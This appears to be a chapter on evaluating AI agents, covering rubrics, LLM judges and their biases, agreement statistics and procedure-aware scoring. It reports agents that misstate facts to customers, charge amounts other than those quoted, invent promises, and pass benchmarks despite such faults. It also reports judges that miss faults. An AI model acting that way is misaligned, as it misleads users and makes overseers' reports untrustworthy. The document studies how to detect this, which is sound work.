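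A rubric can fail a valid solution that its writers did not foresee. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid than theirs. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a benchmark of hacking exercises, reduces the problem by giving credit for milestones, such as recovering a password, whatever tool the agent used. But its checkpoints come from a published solution and are written as if there were only one route. In the refund case, a customer might ask for store credit, which the policy allows, and a criterion that accepts only a payment to the original card would fail the run. The shop will find such cases only if someone reads the runs that failed a criterion and checks whether the customer would have had any complaint. If not, the shop should correct the criterion and rescore the earlier runs, because scores from the old and new versions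 are not comparable.

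## Choosing the graders and checking them against experts

The best grader can differ from one criterion in a rubric to the next. A program can check a refund amount against a database, but checking the accuracy of a policy statement requires understanding what the agent's sentences mean. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a program wherever an explicit rule or a reference value settles the criterion, and language models where grading involves interpreting an argument or its evidence.

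### Which grader for which criterion

Programs are cheap to run and give repeatable results, so they are the best choice for grading the refund amount, the identity check and anything else that leaves a definite trace in the logs. But they are bad at grading free wording. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) note in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that matching strings or counting shared words often misses the meaning of a long answer. For example, a program that looks for "30 days" would fail an agent that wrote "a month".

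An LLM judge suits the policy statement and the customer's questions, because it can recognise a correct answer in any wording and explain its grade. But it sees only what the evaluator gives it. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, a judge that reads only the report can't tell whether this is true.

Some evaluators therefore give the judge tools to run the code, open the files or query the database itself, an approach called agent-as-a-judge. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists evidence an ordinary judge may lack, including the results of running code, the state of a workspace, live web pages and facts outside the model's knowledge. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools, on web searches, file and database work, and office software. Tools raised their scores by about 13 percentage points on average. However, a judge with tools takes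 longer, costs more and can make mistakes in the steps it takes, so it is a poor substitute for a program when a database query would settle the question.

Human experts are the best choice when a criterion rests on professional judgment that nobody has written down, or when a wrong grade would have serious consequences. They are too slow to grade everything, and their verdicts can be inconsistent, as METR's maintainers' were. In the refund case, an experienced clerk's time is best spent grading a sample of runs, so the shop can see how far to trust the other graders.

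### What an LLM judge receives and returns

The evaluator first writes a prompt template. In the simplest template that Dev and colleagues tested, the fixed parts are an instruction describing the grading task, a scale describing every possible score, and the reply format. Only the task and the work being graded change with each item. For an agent, the work is usually the trajectory with some record of its effects. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that handle images, gives its judge the completion criteria and a list of what each run changed in the database.

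The judge model then generates a justification and a grade. Evaluators often set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero so that grading the same run again gives nearly the same result. A program extracts the grade and enters it in the scoring formula. If the program finds no valid grade, it should query the judge again or send the run to a person, because recording a zero would penalize the agent for the judge's failure.

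For the policy criterion, a useful reply would give level 1, name the condition the agent left out, and identify the message where the agent should have mentioned it. A clerk can check this reply in a minute, but would have to grade the conversation again if the reply were only a "1".

### RAND's comparison of five prompting methods

Evaluators have invented many ways to improve on the simple template. Dev and colleagues compared five methods, using five models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges:

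- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the experts' rubric as it stands and grades in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the grader, more explicit rules and examples of difficult cases.
- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets the weights.
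- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that give the smallest grading error.

The last two methods need graded examples to learn from. To save expert time, the team had one model write answers aimed at a particular score and another model grade them, then kept the answers whose grade matched the target score.

Experts had already graded all four datasets. PERSUADE supplied 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions, which three biologists with doctorates graded against checklists of 1 to 22 items. HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 according to how many of three people thought the model had complied. TwistDNA, the only dataset with agents, has 70 trajectories in which an agent tries to order DNA from a supplier, and a biologist scored each from 0 to 6.

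The measure was the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. For GPT-4.1 the errors were:

| Dataset | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | – | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | – | 0.122 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | – | 0.235 | 0.469 |
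| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | – | 0.188 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that the single rubric should be the default. In the table, the elaborate methods did much worse than the single rubric on harmful requests and DNA orders, and most of them roughly tied with it on the other two datasets. This is better evidence than the headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point cut in error. That figure doesn't support the conclusion, because the baseline judges also used a single rubric but were weaker models (Prometheus, an older open model, for harmful requests and GPT-4.1 Nano for DNA orders).

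After prompt optimisation, four of the five models had the same error on DNA orders, 0.188, which suggests the new prompt led them to give nearly every run the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect the method overfitted to the artificial examples. The list of items did help weaker judges with the biology checklists. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, perhaps because small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

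The team also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and after adjustment for differences between graders, their error was 3 points higher than the model's. Three research assistants graded the biology answers, and their error was not statistically significantly different from the model's. Grading 47 essays took an assistant five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents.

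All five judges were non-reasoning models from 2024 or 2025, so the exact errors are out of date. It probably still makes sense to start with the rubric as the experts wrote it, and to adopt something more complicated only if it comes closer to expert grades on your own runs.

### Biases of LLM judges

Random errors mostly cancel out over many runs, but a bias pushes scores in the same direction each time. The three biases that researchers have studied most concern the order of the answers, their length, and the model that wrote them.

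Order matters when a judge compares two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19. Older open models can be much worse. The four model families tested in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

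Repeating the test in the same order won't expose this bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was both the most biased judge and the most consistent, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Evaluators can correct for the bias by running both orders and counting a reversal as a tie. A judge that scores one run at a time against a rubric avoids the problem.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge), and they suggest that length bias has largely faded. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges of images and text and found that a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning swayed them more than changing the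 order did. Changing the length while keeping the meaning fixed is a more direct test than a correlation across natural answers, so the padding test from the previous section is still worth running.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often prefers its own family's answers may be right that they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. In all four families, judges supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding human preferences to the analysis did not shrink the effect. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, since judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

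These were again older models choosing between two answers. Awuni and colleagues report that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same preference in rubric-based grading, though *Judging the Judges* got mixed results. It is easy to use a judge from a different company than the agent's model. An evaluator comparing agents from several companies can check whether the ranking changes with a different judge.

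### What a panel of judges adds

Another common remedy is to let several judges vote. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether real judges come close to this. Nine models from seven families answered three sets of 1,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen.

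The judges tended to fail on the same questions. On the main dataset, the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

With a correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

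However, an evaluator can't know which judge is best without expert grades. Kohli points out that earlier work found panels better than the average judge. A panel therefore gives some protection against picking a bad judge, but it is a poor replacement for checking the judges against expert grades.

Panels add more when each judge collects its own evidence. In Jung and Na (2026), *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, 32 judges each held their own conversations with a chatbot before scoring it. Eight judges reached 82% of the full panel's score reliability but found only 42% of the distinct problems. The other 24 were therefore useful mainly for finding more problems, and much less for making the score more reliable.

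### Grading a sample with experts

The shop needs expert grades for a sample of runs to find out how good its judge is. *MM-ToolSandBox* describes a sound procedure. The team drew 20 trajectories at random from each of five agent configurations, and three experts independently graded all 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which tends to bias people towards agreeing with it.

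The experts in *MM-ToolSandBox* also received the same information as the judge, so any disagreement had to come from how they interpreted it. But both would miss anything the prompt left out. If the shop forgot to include a clause of its refund policy, the clerks and the judge could agree on the wrong grade. At least one clerk should look at some runs with full access to the records.

Before checking the judge, the shop should measure how well the experts agree with each other. The two raters whom Awuni and colleagues retained made the same choice on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. When experts differ that much, a judge's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence about the judge, and the criterion may need rewriting. In Jung and Na's study, the judges' scores differed from people's by 0.188 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's scores differed from each other's by 0.201. Each person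 had held a separate conversation with the chatbot, so part of both gaps comes from differences in what the chatbot said.

Once the experts have settled their disagreements, the shop can compare their agreed grades with the judge's. Suppose the results for 100 runs are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Expert fails** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
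| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

They agree on 88 runs. That sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random:

$$p_e = 0.80 \times 0.84 + 0.20 \times 0.16 = 0.704, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.704}{1 - 0.704} \approx 0.59.$$

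The judge's agreement is 59% of the way from chance to perfect. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa still mixes two kinds of error that matter differently to the shop. The judge's sensitivity, the share of good runs it passes, is 76/80, or 95%. Its specificity, the share of bad runs it fails, is only 12/20, or 60%, so it passes two in five bad runs. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad runs. If 95% of the runs were good and the judge kept the same error rates, agreement would rise to 93% but kappa would fall to 0.44. The two error rates are more informative than either agreement or kappa.

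Published agreement figures often leave out details that readers need to interpret them. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports agreement with its judge on 43 of 50 runs. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, and the total doesn't show which kind of error the judge made. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for agents' subgoals, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which raises the figures.

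### Correcting a judged pass rate

With the error rates in hand, the shop can correct the judge's results for a new batch of runs. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge passes most of the good runs and some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

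$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge passes 73% of the new runs, the true rate is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.33/0.55, or 60%. At that rate, out of every 100 runs, the judge passes 57 of the 60 good ones and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 73.

The errors also make agents look more alike than they are. An agent with a true rate of 80% would get 84% from this judge, so a real difference of 20 points between the two agents would appear as 11 points.

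The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for error in both the judged runs and the expert sample. With 1,000 judged runs and the 100 expert-graded ones, the 95% interval for the shop is about 40% to 75%. Most of this width comes from estimating the specificity from only 20 bad runs. If experts graded 100 runs of the new agent without any judge, the interval would be roughly 50% to 70%.

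The correction becomes worthwhile when the expert sample is larger or when the shop can reuse it for many agents. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample, then adding more good runs or more bad runs, whichever contribute more to the uncertainty. The shop must not choose the extra runs by the judge's verdict, because that would distort the error rates it is trying to measure.

Reuse is safe only if the judge has the same error rates for every agent, which is often not the case. Suppose the new agent explains its bad refunds so convincingly that the judge catches 45% of them instead of 60%. The same judged rate of 73% would then imply a true rate of 45%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind when two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity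 added up to 1.38 for one model and only 1.09 for the other, where 1 means the judge is no better than chance. Applying one model's error rates to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

Fiedler recommends checking $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J, separately for each model. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. The shop's judge has a J of 0.55. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, applying the same correction to both gave worse comparisons than the raw scores. Another method, PPI++, starts from expert grades of the agent and uses the judge's scores only to refine them. It was steadier in these simulations but needs a new sample of expert grades for each agent.

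The correction also fails when experts have found too few examples of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* based one of its specificity estimates on only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. A judge that misses most faults is also a poor starting point, because the true fault rate could be almost anything when the judge reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a judge in a commercial system, which caught about a fifth of the known fault patterns.

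Conditions for this correction are better in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The correction still depends on these rates holding across all 65,704 pairs in the study. A corrected rate also describes only the whole batch, so the shop can't use it to identify which customers received a wrong refund.

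### Measures for ordered scales

For criteria with ordered levels, plain kappa ignores how far apart two scores are. Suppose an expert and two judges each score 100 policy statements from 0 to 2, and all three give 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. Each judge disagrees with the expert on 20 statements, so both have a kappa of 0.70. But the first judge's errors are all one level out, while the second judge's are all two levels out, with a 2 for ten false statements and a 0 for ten complete ones.

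Weighted kappa distinguishes the two by counting larger misses more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the observed share of items that get level $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. With the common choice $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, a miss by two levels costs four times as much as a miss by one. The first judge then scores 0.83 and the second 0.33. The penalties are another judgment about the spacing of the levels, so a report should state which ones it used.

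Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of graders and allows missing scores, so it suits a shop whose five clerks have each graded a different part of the sample. The evaluator again chooses how to measure the distance between two scores.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between graders and noise. For the average of $k$ graders it is

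$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}})/k}.$$

In one of Jung and Na's experiments, 29.0% of the variation came from the tasks, 0.3% from the judges and 70.6% from noise. This gives an intraclass correlation of 0.29 for a single judge and 0.93 for the average of all 32. They class values below 0.50 as poor and above 0.90 as excellent, with 0.75 separating moderate from good, so a single judge's reliability is poor and the average's is excellent. An intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of graders averaged. It also falls when all the items are of similar quality, even if the graders are just as careful.

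### Two judges and four checks in investment research

Tian and colleagues at the financial-data company Gildata combined many of these elements in November 2026. They gave 62 investment-research tasks to each of three agents, Codex, DSH and OpenClaw, which produced 186 records. Of the tasks, 14 involved finding facts and figures, 15 multi-step financial analysis, 27 time-sensitive information and six open-ended research.

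The graders scored up to eight dimensions from 0 to 5. Five concerned the finished work: correctness, coverage, evidence, analysis and the quality of the deliverable. The other three concerned the path the agent took, its recovery from failures and its efficiency. Each task had its own weights, and if graders couldn't assess a dimension, the team left it out and rescaled the rest. Programs checked what they could, and two LLM judges independently scored the criteria that needed interpretation. When the judges differed substantially, the case went to an expert.

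The team also checked the evaluation itself. Before scoring, they verified that each record linked the right task, run and criteria (input integrity), that the reference information was correct and from the right period (reference integrity), and that the report and trajectory were complete and consistent (evidence integrity). After scoring, they checked that the grades followed the rules and matched the stated reasons and evidence (grading integrity). No record failed the input check, but 35 failed the reference check, 28 the evidence check and 90 the grading check, with some failing more than one. The team repaired every failure before accepting the scores.

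Errors in the answer key are easy to overlook. If the key uses the wrong quarter, an agent that gives the right figure for the right quarter will look wrong, and better judges wouldn't fix that. Without the check, the error would have appeared only as a lower score for the agent.

The final results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Agent | Finished work | Execution | Overall before expert review | Overall after expert review |
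|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.07 | 86.05 | 83.04 | 82.94 |
| DSH | 78.41 | 81.90 | 79.29 | 77.75 |
| OpenClaw | 76.00 | 81.87 | 77.46 | 76.99 |

Expert review left the order unchanged but cut DSH's lead over OpenClaw from 1.83 points to 0.76. Codex's lead looks more secure because it had the highest average for both finished work and execution on all four types of task. Leaving out the efficiency dimension widened Codex's lead over OpenClaw, the most efficient agent, from 7.2% to 8.2%.

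The two judges produced 484 pairs of scores, each for a single dimension. The procedure accepted 248 pairs and sent the other 236 (48.8%) for further examination. Of these, 201 needed review and 35 came with a proposed correction. Experts resolved all of them.

The 48.8% is the share of cases that needed another look, not an error rate. A referral alone doesn't establish which judge was wrong, or whether the judges differed because the criterion was vague enough that two careful experts would also have disagreed. Tian and colleagues say that the number of incorrect original judgments can't be determined from their totals. The 35 proposed corrections (7.2% of all pairs) are not a count of errors either, because the other 201 referred cases may also have contained some.

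A score can also be wrong without being referred to an expert. Kohli's judges often made the same mistake on the same question, which can lead them to agree on a wrong score. The 248 accepted pairs could contain errors that this procedure would never send to an expert. Estimating how many would require experts to grade a random sample of those pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

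## Scoring the reasoning and the steps taken

Tian and colleagues scored the path an agent took separately from its finished report. Evaluators often call this kind of score "reasoning quality", a phrase that covers three different things. Suppose the refund agent writes that an order is 12 days old and therefore inside the 30-day window, then checks eligibility and pays. An evaluator could ask whether the written argument is sound, whether the agent chose sensible steps, or whether it followed the shop's rules. The answers can differ, since an agent can argue well and then skip the eligibility check.

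The three questions also need different evidence. To judge the argument, a grader reads the reasoning text alongside the information the agent had at that point, and usually rates it. To judge the steps, the grader reads the tool calls and their results, then counts the milestones reached or compares the sequence with a reference. To judge compliance, the grader also needs the written policy and everything the agent told the customer, and marks each rule as kept or broken.

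### A 1-to-10 scale for written reasoning

*Learning to Adapt* (2026), a paper on training web agents, includes its full instructions for grading reasoning from 1 to 10. The judge, GPT-4o, sees the task, the screenshots, the agent's reasoning and the proposed action. The instructions tell it to ignore whether the action was the best one available, because a second scale covers that. In shortened form, the levels are:

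| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Clear and accurate, closely tied to the action, nothing invented, short if the task is simple |
| 7–8 | Mostly clear and accurate, still tied to the action, with minor omissions or slight wordiness |
| 5–6 | Partly accurate, with noticeable gaps, vague steps or a weak link to the action |
| 3–4 | Several logical problems, unclear or needlessly wordy, with a weak or contradictory link to the action |
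| 1–2 | Largely incoherent or irrelevant, contradicted by the action, or blind to the rules or the page |

One of the paper's examples shows how hard these levels are to tell apart. The task is to browse video-game accessories under $999.99. At the third step, the agent writes that it will click the price filter that matches the range, and clicks it. The level descriptions support three different scores for this step. One grader could call it suitably short reasoning for a simple task (9–10), another could count the failure to name the filter's range as a minor omission (7–8), and a third could call the step vague (5–6).

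The lower levels overlap too. A weak link to the action fits both 5–6 and 3–4, and a contradiction fits both 3–4 and 1–2. Only the top level mentions invented facts, so a clear argument with one invented detail has no obvious score. No criterion separates a 7 from an 8. The scale also combines accuracy, length and the link to the action, so a 6 could mean a wordy but correct argument or a brief one with an error.

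The ten-point scale probably has only about three usable levels: sound, flawed and useless. Two people grading the same 50 steps could test this, but the paper reports no comparison with human graders where it describes the scale. The paper averages the scores and maps them linearly to a range from 0 to 1, which assumes equal steps between levels that graders may not be able to tell apart.

The refund shop would do better with separate yes/no criteria. Does every fact in the reasoning appear in a tool reply, the policy or the customer's messages? Does the conclusion follow from those facts? Did the agent then do what it concluded it should? A clerk who disagrees with a grade can point to the line that settles it.

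Even a perfect score of 10 would not show whether the reasoning led to the action. The paper uses this scale to assess training examples, many of which began with an action that an agent had already taken while exploring a website. With GPT-4o's help, the team then worked backwards to a task and to reasoning that would justify the action.

### Milestones

Scoring the steps avoids some of these problems, because tool calls leave a definite record. Milestones work like the checkpoints that earn partial credit on long tasks. For a refund, they could be verifying the customer, locating the order, confirming eligibility, making the correct payment and giving an accurate explanation. An agent that reaches the first three before the payment tool fails gets 3/5, and one that stops after verifying the customer gets 1/5.

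A milestone should describe a result, so that the agent can reach it in any way that works. *A Framework for Evaluating Goal-Based AI Agents*, a white paper from the business automation vendor Automation Anywhere, gives each milestone an expected state and a separate field for acceptable differences in the path. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* links each checklist item to a source quotation and a way to verify the item, and lets the grader abstain.

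Counting milestones works best when the task has a natural order, as in the hacking exercises of *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, where an agent that has passed four checkpoints is further along than one that has passed two. On a task with several routes, the count may show only which route the agent took.

Milestones also miss harmful extra steps. An agent that pays the correct refund twice still reaches all five milestones in the example above. The shop therefore also needs to check that nothing else in its records changed.

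### Comparison with a reference path

Another method compares the agent's steps with those of a known good run. Suppose the reference run has six steps: verify the customer, find the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund and reply. An agent finds the order before verifying the customer and doesn't read the policy, but otherwise follows the reference. It doesn't need to read the policy because the eligibility tool returns the relevant rule. The customer gets the right refund and an accurate explanation.

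A strict comparison fails this run. A softer one measures the longest series of reference steps that the agent took in the same order, here four of six, or 0.67. If the comparison checks only tool names, an agent that follows all six steps but pays the wrong amount scores 1.00. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluators for matching a single path, which penalises legitimate alternatives.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures how often this can happen on a simulated support desk with seven tools, a scripted agent that always acts correctly, and a program that checks eight rules. Mohammadi also tried a rule requiring the script's order of steps. It flagged all 50 runs in which the agent had fetched the order again instead of the policy, and none of the 100 clean runs, which all followed the script. When a real language model did the work, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs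 that had passed the eight-rule check. Some of those 27 may have had a fault that the eight rules missed, but a rule that rejects more than half of apparently acceptable runs is a poor basis for a score.

The shop can require only the parts of the sequence that matter. The agent must verify identity before checking eligibility, and check eligibility before payment, but it can look up the policy and the customer's order in either sequence. A program can run a yes/no check on the log for each constraint.

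A short list of constraints cannot cover the many routes a coding task allows. *AgentLens* (2026) compares a coding run with a graph of states for the task and scores it from 0 to 100. Two parts of the score measure how many of the expected states the agent reached, one taking order into account and the other ignoring it. The other two measure whether the agent moved sensibly between stages of the work and whether it divided its time among them in a typical pattern. Backtracking lowers the score, although it is sometimes the right response to an error. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) grades the finished trajectory against weighted criteria, without a reference path. Among failed runs, it can give a higher score to the one that came closer to the faulty code.

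A method that counts deviations must also decide how much each one matters. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated steps that change the environment from steps that only look something up. Each additional deviation in a step that changed the environment reduced the odds of success by up to 92% in τ-bench's airline tasks and up to 96% in its retail tasks. With a 92% reduction in the odds, an agent with a 60% chance of success would fall to about 11% after one such deviation. A score that deducts the same amount for a redundant lookup and a wrong payment would hide this difference.

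Automation Anywhere reports outcome and path separately, which gives four combinations. One of these, the "scrappy win", is a correct result reached by a risky or wasteful path. Scrappy wins made up 22.0% of GPT-4o mini's runs and 13.6% of GPT-4.1's, though these figures come from the vendor's own data and grader. Averaging the two scores would make a scrappy win look much like the opposite case, in which the agent follows the right procedure but makes an error in the final output.

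### Compliance with rules

An agent can take an efficient path and still break a rule. In Mohammadi's testbed, as in many real payment systems, the refund tool pays whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. If the agent skips the check but the customer is eligible, the outcome and final reply are the same as in a correct run. A program can find the missing check in the log, but errors in prose are harder to detect this way. Mohammadi's eight rules caught none of the 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise.

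Scoring agents on a single rule can reveal differences that outcome scores miss. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids, and used an LLM judge to look for runs in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly the same chance of passing a task five times out of five.

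### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In March 2026, Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus published a broader method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation in *Beyond Task Completion*. It separates three kinds of action: reading (retrieving information), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending a message to the user). An ordinary log of tool calls covers the first two, so an evaluator who checks only that log can't tell whether the agent told the user the truth.

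The method compares messages, actions, tool replies and the policy with one another. Suppose a customer wants to move a $200 flight from 5 March to 7 March, and the policy sets a $50 fee. The four checks could fail as follows:

| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Messages with tool replies | The agent tells the customer that the fare was $150 |
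| Policy faithfulness | Messages with the policy | The agent tells the customer that the change is free |
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | The agent changes the flight without asking for confirmation |
| Execution consistency | Messages with actions | The agent reports a change that it never made |

Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes (intent) and answered every direct question. A run counts as a gated success only if it passes the benchmark's own test and all six checks:

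$$U' = U \times I_{\text{data}} \times I_{\text{policy said}} \times I_{\text{policy done}} \times I_{\text{execution}} \times I_{\text{intent}} \times I_{\text{questions}}.$$

Here $U$ is the benchmark's result and every factor is 0 or 1, so a single failed check makes $U$ zero. Cao and colleagues also scored tone, privacy and use of the right account, but left them out of the formula because all the agents had perfect scores on them. They report speed, cost and the burden on the user separately.

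They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task. GPT-4.1 played the customer. GPT-5 was the judge and read the policy, the task's reference information and the whole transcript. In the table, the corrupt share is the share of original successes that failed at least one gate.

| Agent | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share | All four runs succeed | All four succeed after gating |
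|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retail** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| **Airline** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. In retail, Mistral led Kimi 0.68 to 0.61 on the ordinary success rate but trailed it 0.16 to 0.27 on the gated rate.

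Much of GPT-5's problem was inconsistency. It completed 87% of the retail tasks without a violation in at least one of four runs, but only 24% in all four. Mistral completed only 36% without a violation in at least one run. It answered nearly all of customers' questions, but in airline runs it passed the data check only 45% of the time, so many of its answers contained errors or made-up information.

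Two examples show how these runs passed the benchmark. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found a regular membership, then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the run passed. In another, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. He agreed, and it charged his gift card $209. The final booking matched the answer key and the task didn't require any particular figure in the messages, so this run passed too.

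### Testing the result

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, which raises the common concern that a judge will favour its own model. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes, and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. Removing the false alarms lowers the corrupt shares only to about 25%, 35% and 75%. The judge was evidently not much more likely to flag the other agents' runs wrongly than GPT-5's.

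The judge could still have overlooked more violations by GPT-5 than by other agents. If GPT-5 misreads a policy clause when acting as an agent, it may misread the clause the same way when judging and find nothing wrong. The manual review can't reveal these misses because it covered only runs that the judge had flagged. The two smaller checks also measured false alarms but not misses. One compared flagged errors with the actions each task required, and the other confirmed 89% of 150 randomly chosen assessments.

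The change in ranking is less likely to be due to self-preference, since it concerns Kimi and Mistral, but it occurred in retail and the full review covered only airline runs. The retail figures allow a rough test. If false alarms were equally common for both agents, about 61% of the flagged runs would have to be false alarms for Mistral to draw level with Kimi. In the airline review, about 5% were. Missed violations could also undo the change, but only if roughly 40% of Kimi's apparently clean successes contained a violation and none of Mistral's did.

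To estimate how many faults a judge misses, an evaluator needs runs with known faults. Mohammadi made 300 of them by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the tool calls, then compared the judge's verdicts on each faulty run and its clean original. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching clean runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model, Qwen 2.5 14B, was given all the steps and instructed to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

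But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, which resemble the false statements that the policy-faithfulness check is supposed to find. GPT-5 is a much stronger judge, so this rate doesn't apply to it. The result is still a reason to suspect that the published corrupt shares leave out some false statements. Running the same test on GPT-5 would show how many it misses.

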